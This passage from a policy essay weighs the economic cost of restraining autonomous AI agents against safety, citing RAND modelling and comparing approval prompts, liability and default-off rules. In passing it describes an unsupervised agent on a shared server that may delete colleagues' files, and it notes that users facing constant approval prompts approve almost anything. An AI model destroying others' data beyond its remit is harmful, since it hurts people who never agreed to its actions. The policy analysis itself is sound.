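RAND's comparison of Tool World with Agent World gives a rough upper limit on the economic cost of restraint. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, according to Sytsma. A few extreme runs raise that average, including some in which Agent World is hundreds of times richer or more. The median growth advantage of 2.6 percentage points a year, compounded over 20 years, makes Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large.

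Sytsma also estimates that staying in Tool World would be justified only if the benefits the model leaves out, such as safety and stability, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Avoiding a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed 12 to 28 years' worth of today's output would be worth about that much. Whether to accept the lost output therefore depends on how likely a disaster on that scale seems.

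But hardly any of the measures described above would create Tool World, where AI can never replace a worker. The largest gains in the model, 25 percentage points of growth or more by 2045, appear only when AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Requiring an email agent to ask before it deletes anything would reduce those gains very little. Sytsma also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that adopting a risky technology gradually can be the best policy because it gives people time to learn about the dangers.

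A more direct objection to restraint is that people choose autonomous products because those products help them. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, predicts that AI will give people "more capability and agency," and in a November post he and Brockman credit competition with giving people choice. Many Claude Code users took the trouble to write rules that let the agent work without asking, which supports this argument. A law that brought back a prompt for every action would take away something they wanted. It might not make them safer, because people who see hundreds of prompts approve almost anything.

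That argument is strong against requiring constant approval but weaker against liability. A programmer who runs an agent unsupervised on a shared server saves time, while colleagues may lose their files. Liability for any lost files still lets the programmer use the agent and discourages only the uses that cost more than they are worth.

Use of a feature is also weak evidence of what users want when the company turned it on for them, as happened with many people who use auto mode. A law could require companies to leave unattended work off until a user turns it on, which would take a few seconds. Regulators would have to check what "off" means in each product, though, because a return to constant approval prompts could leave users less safe.
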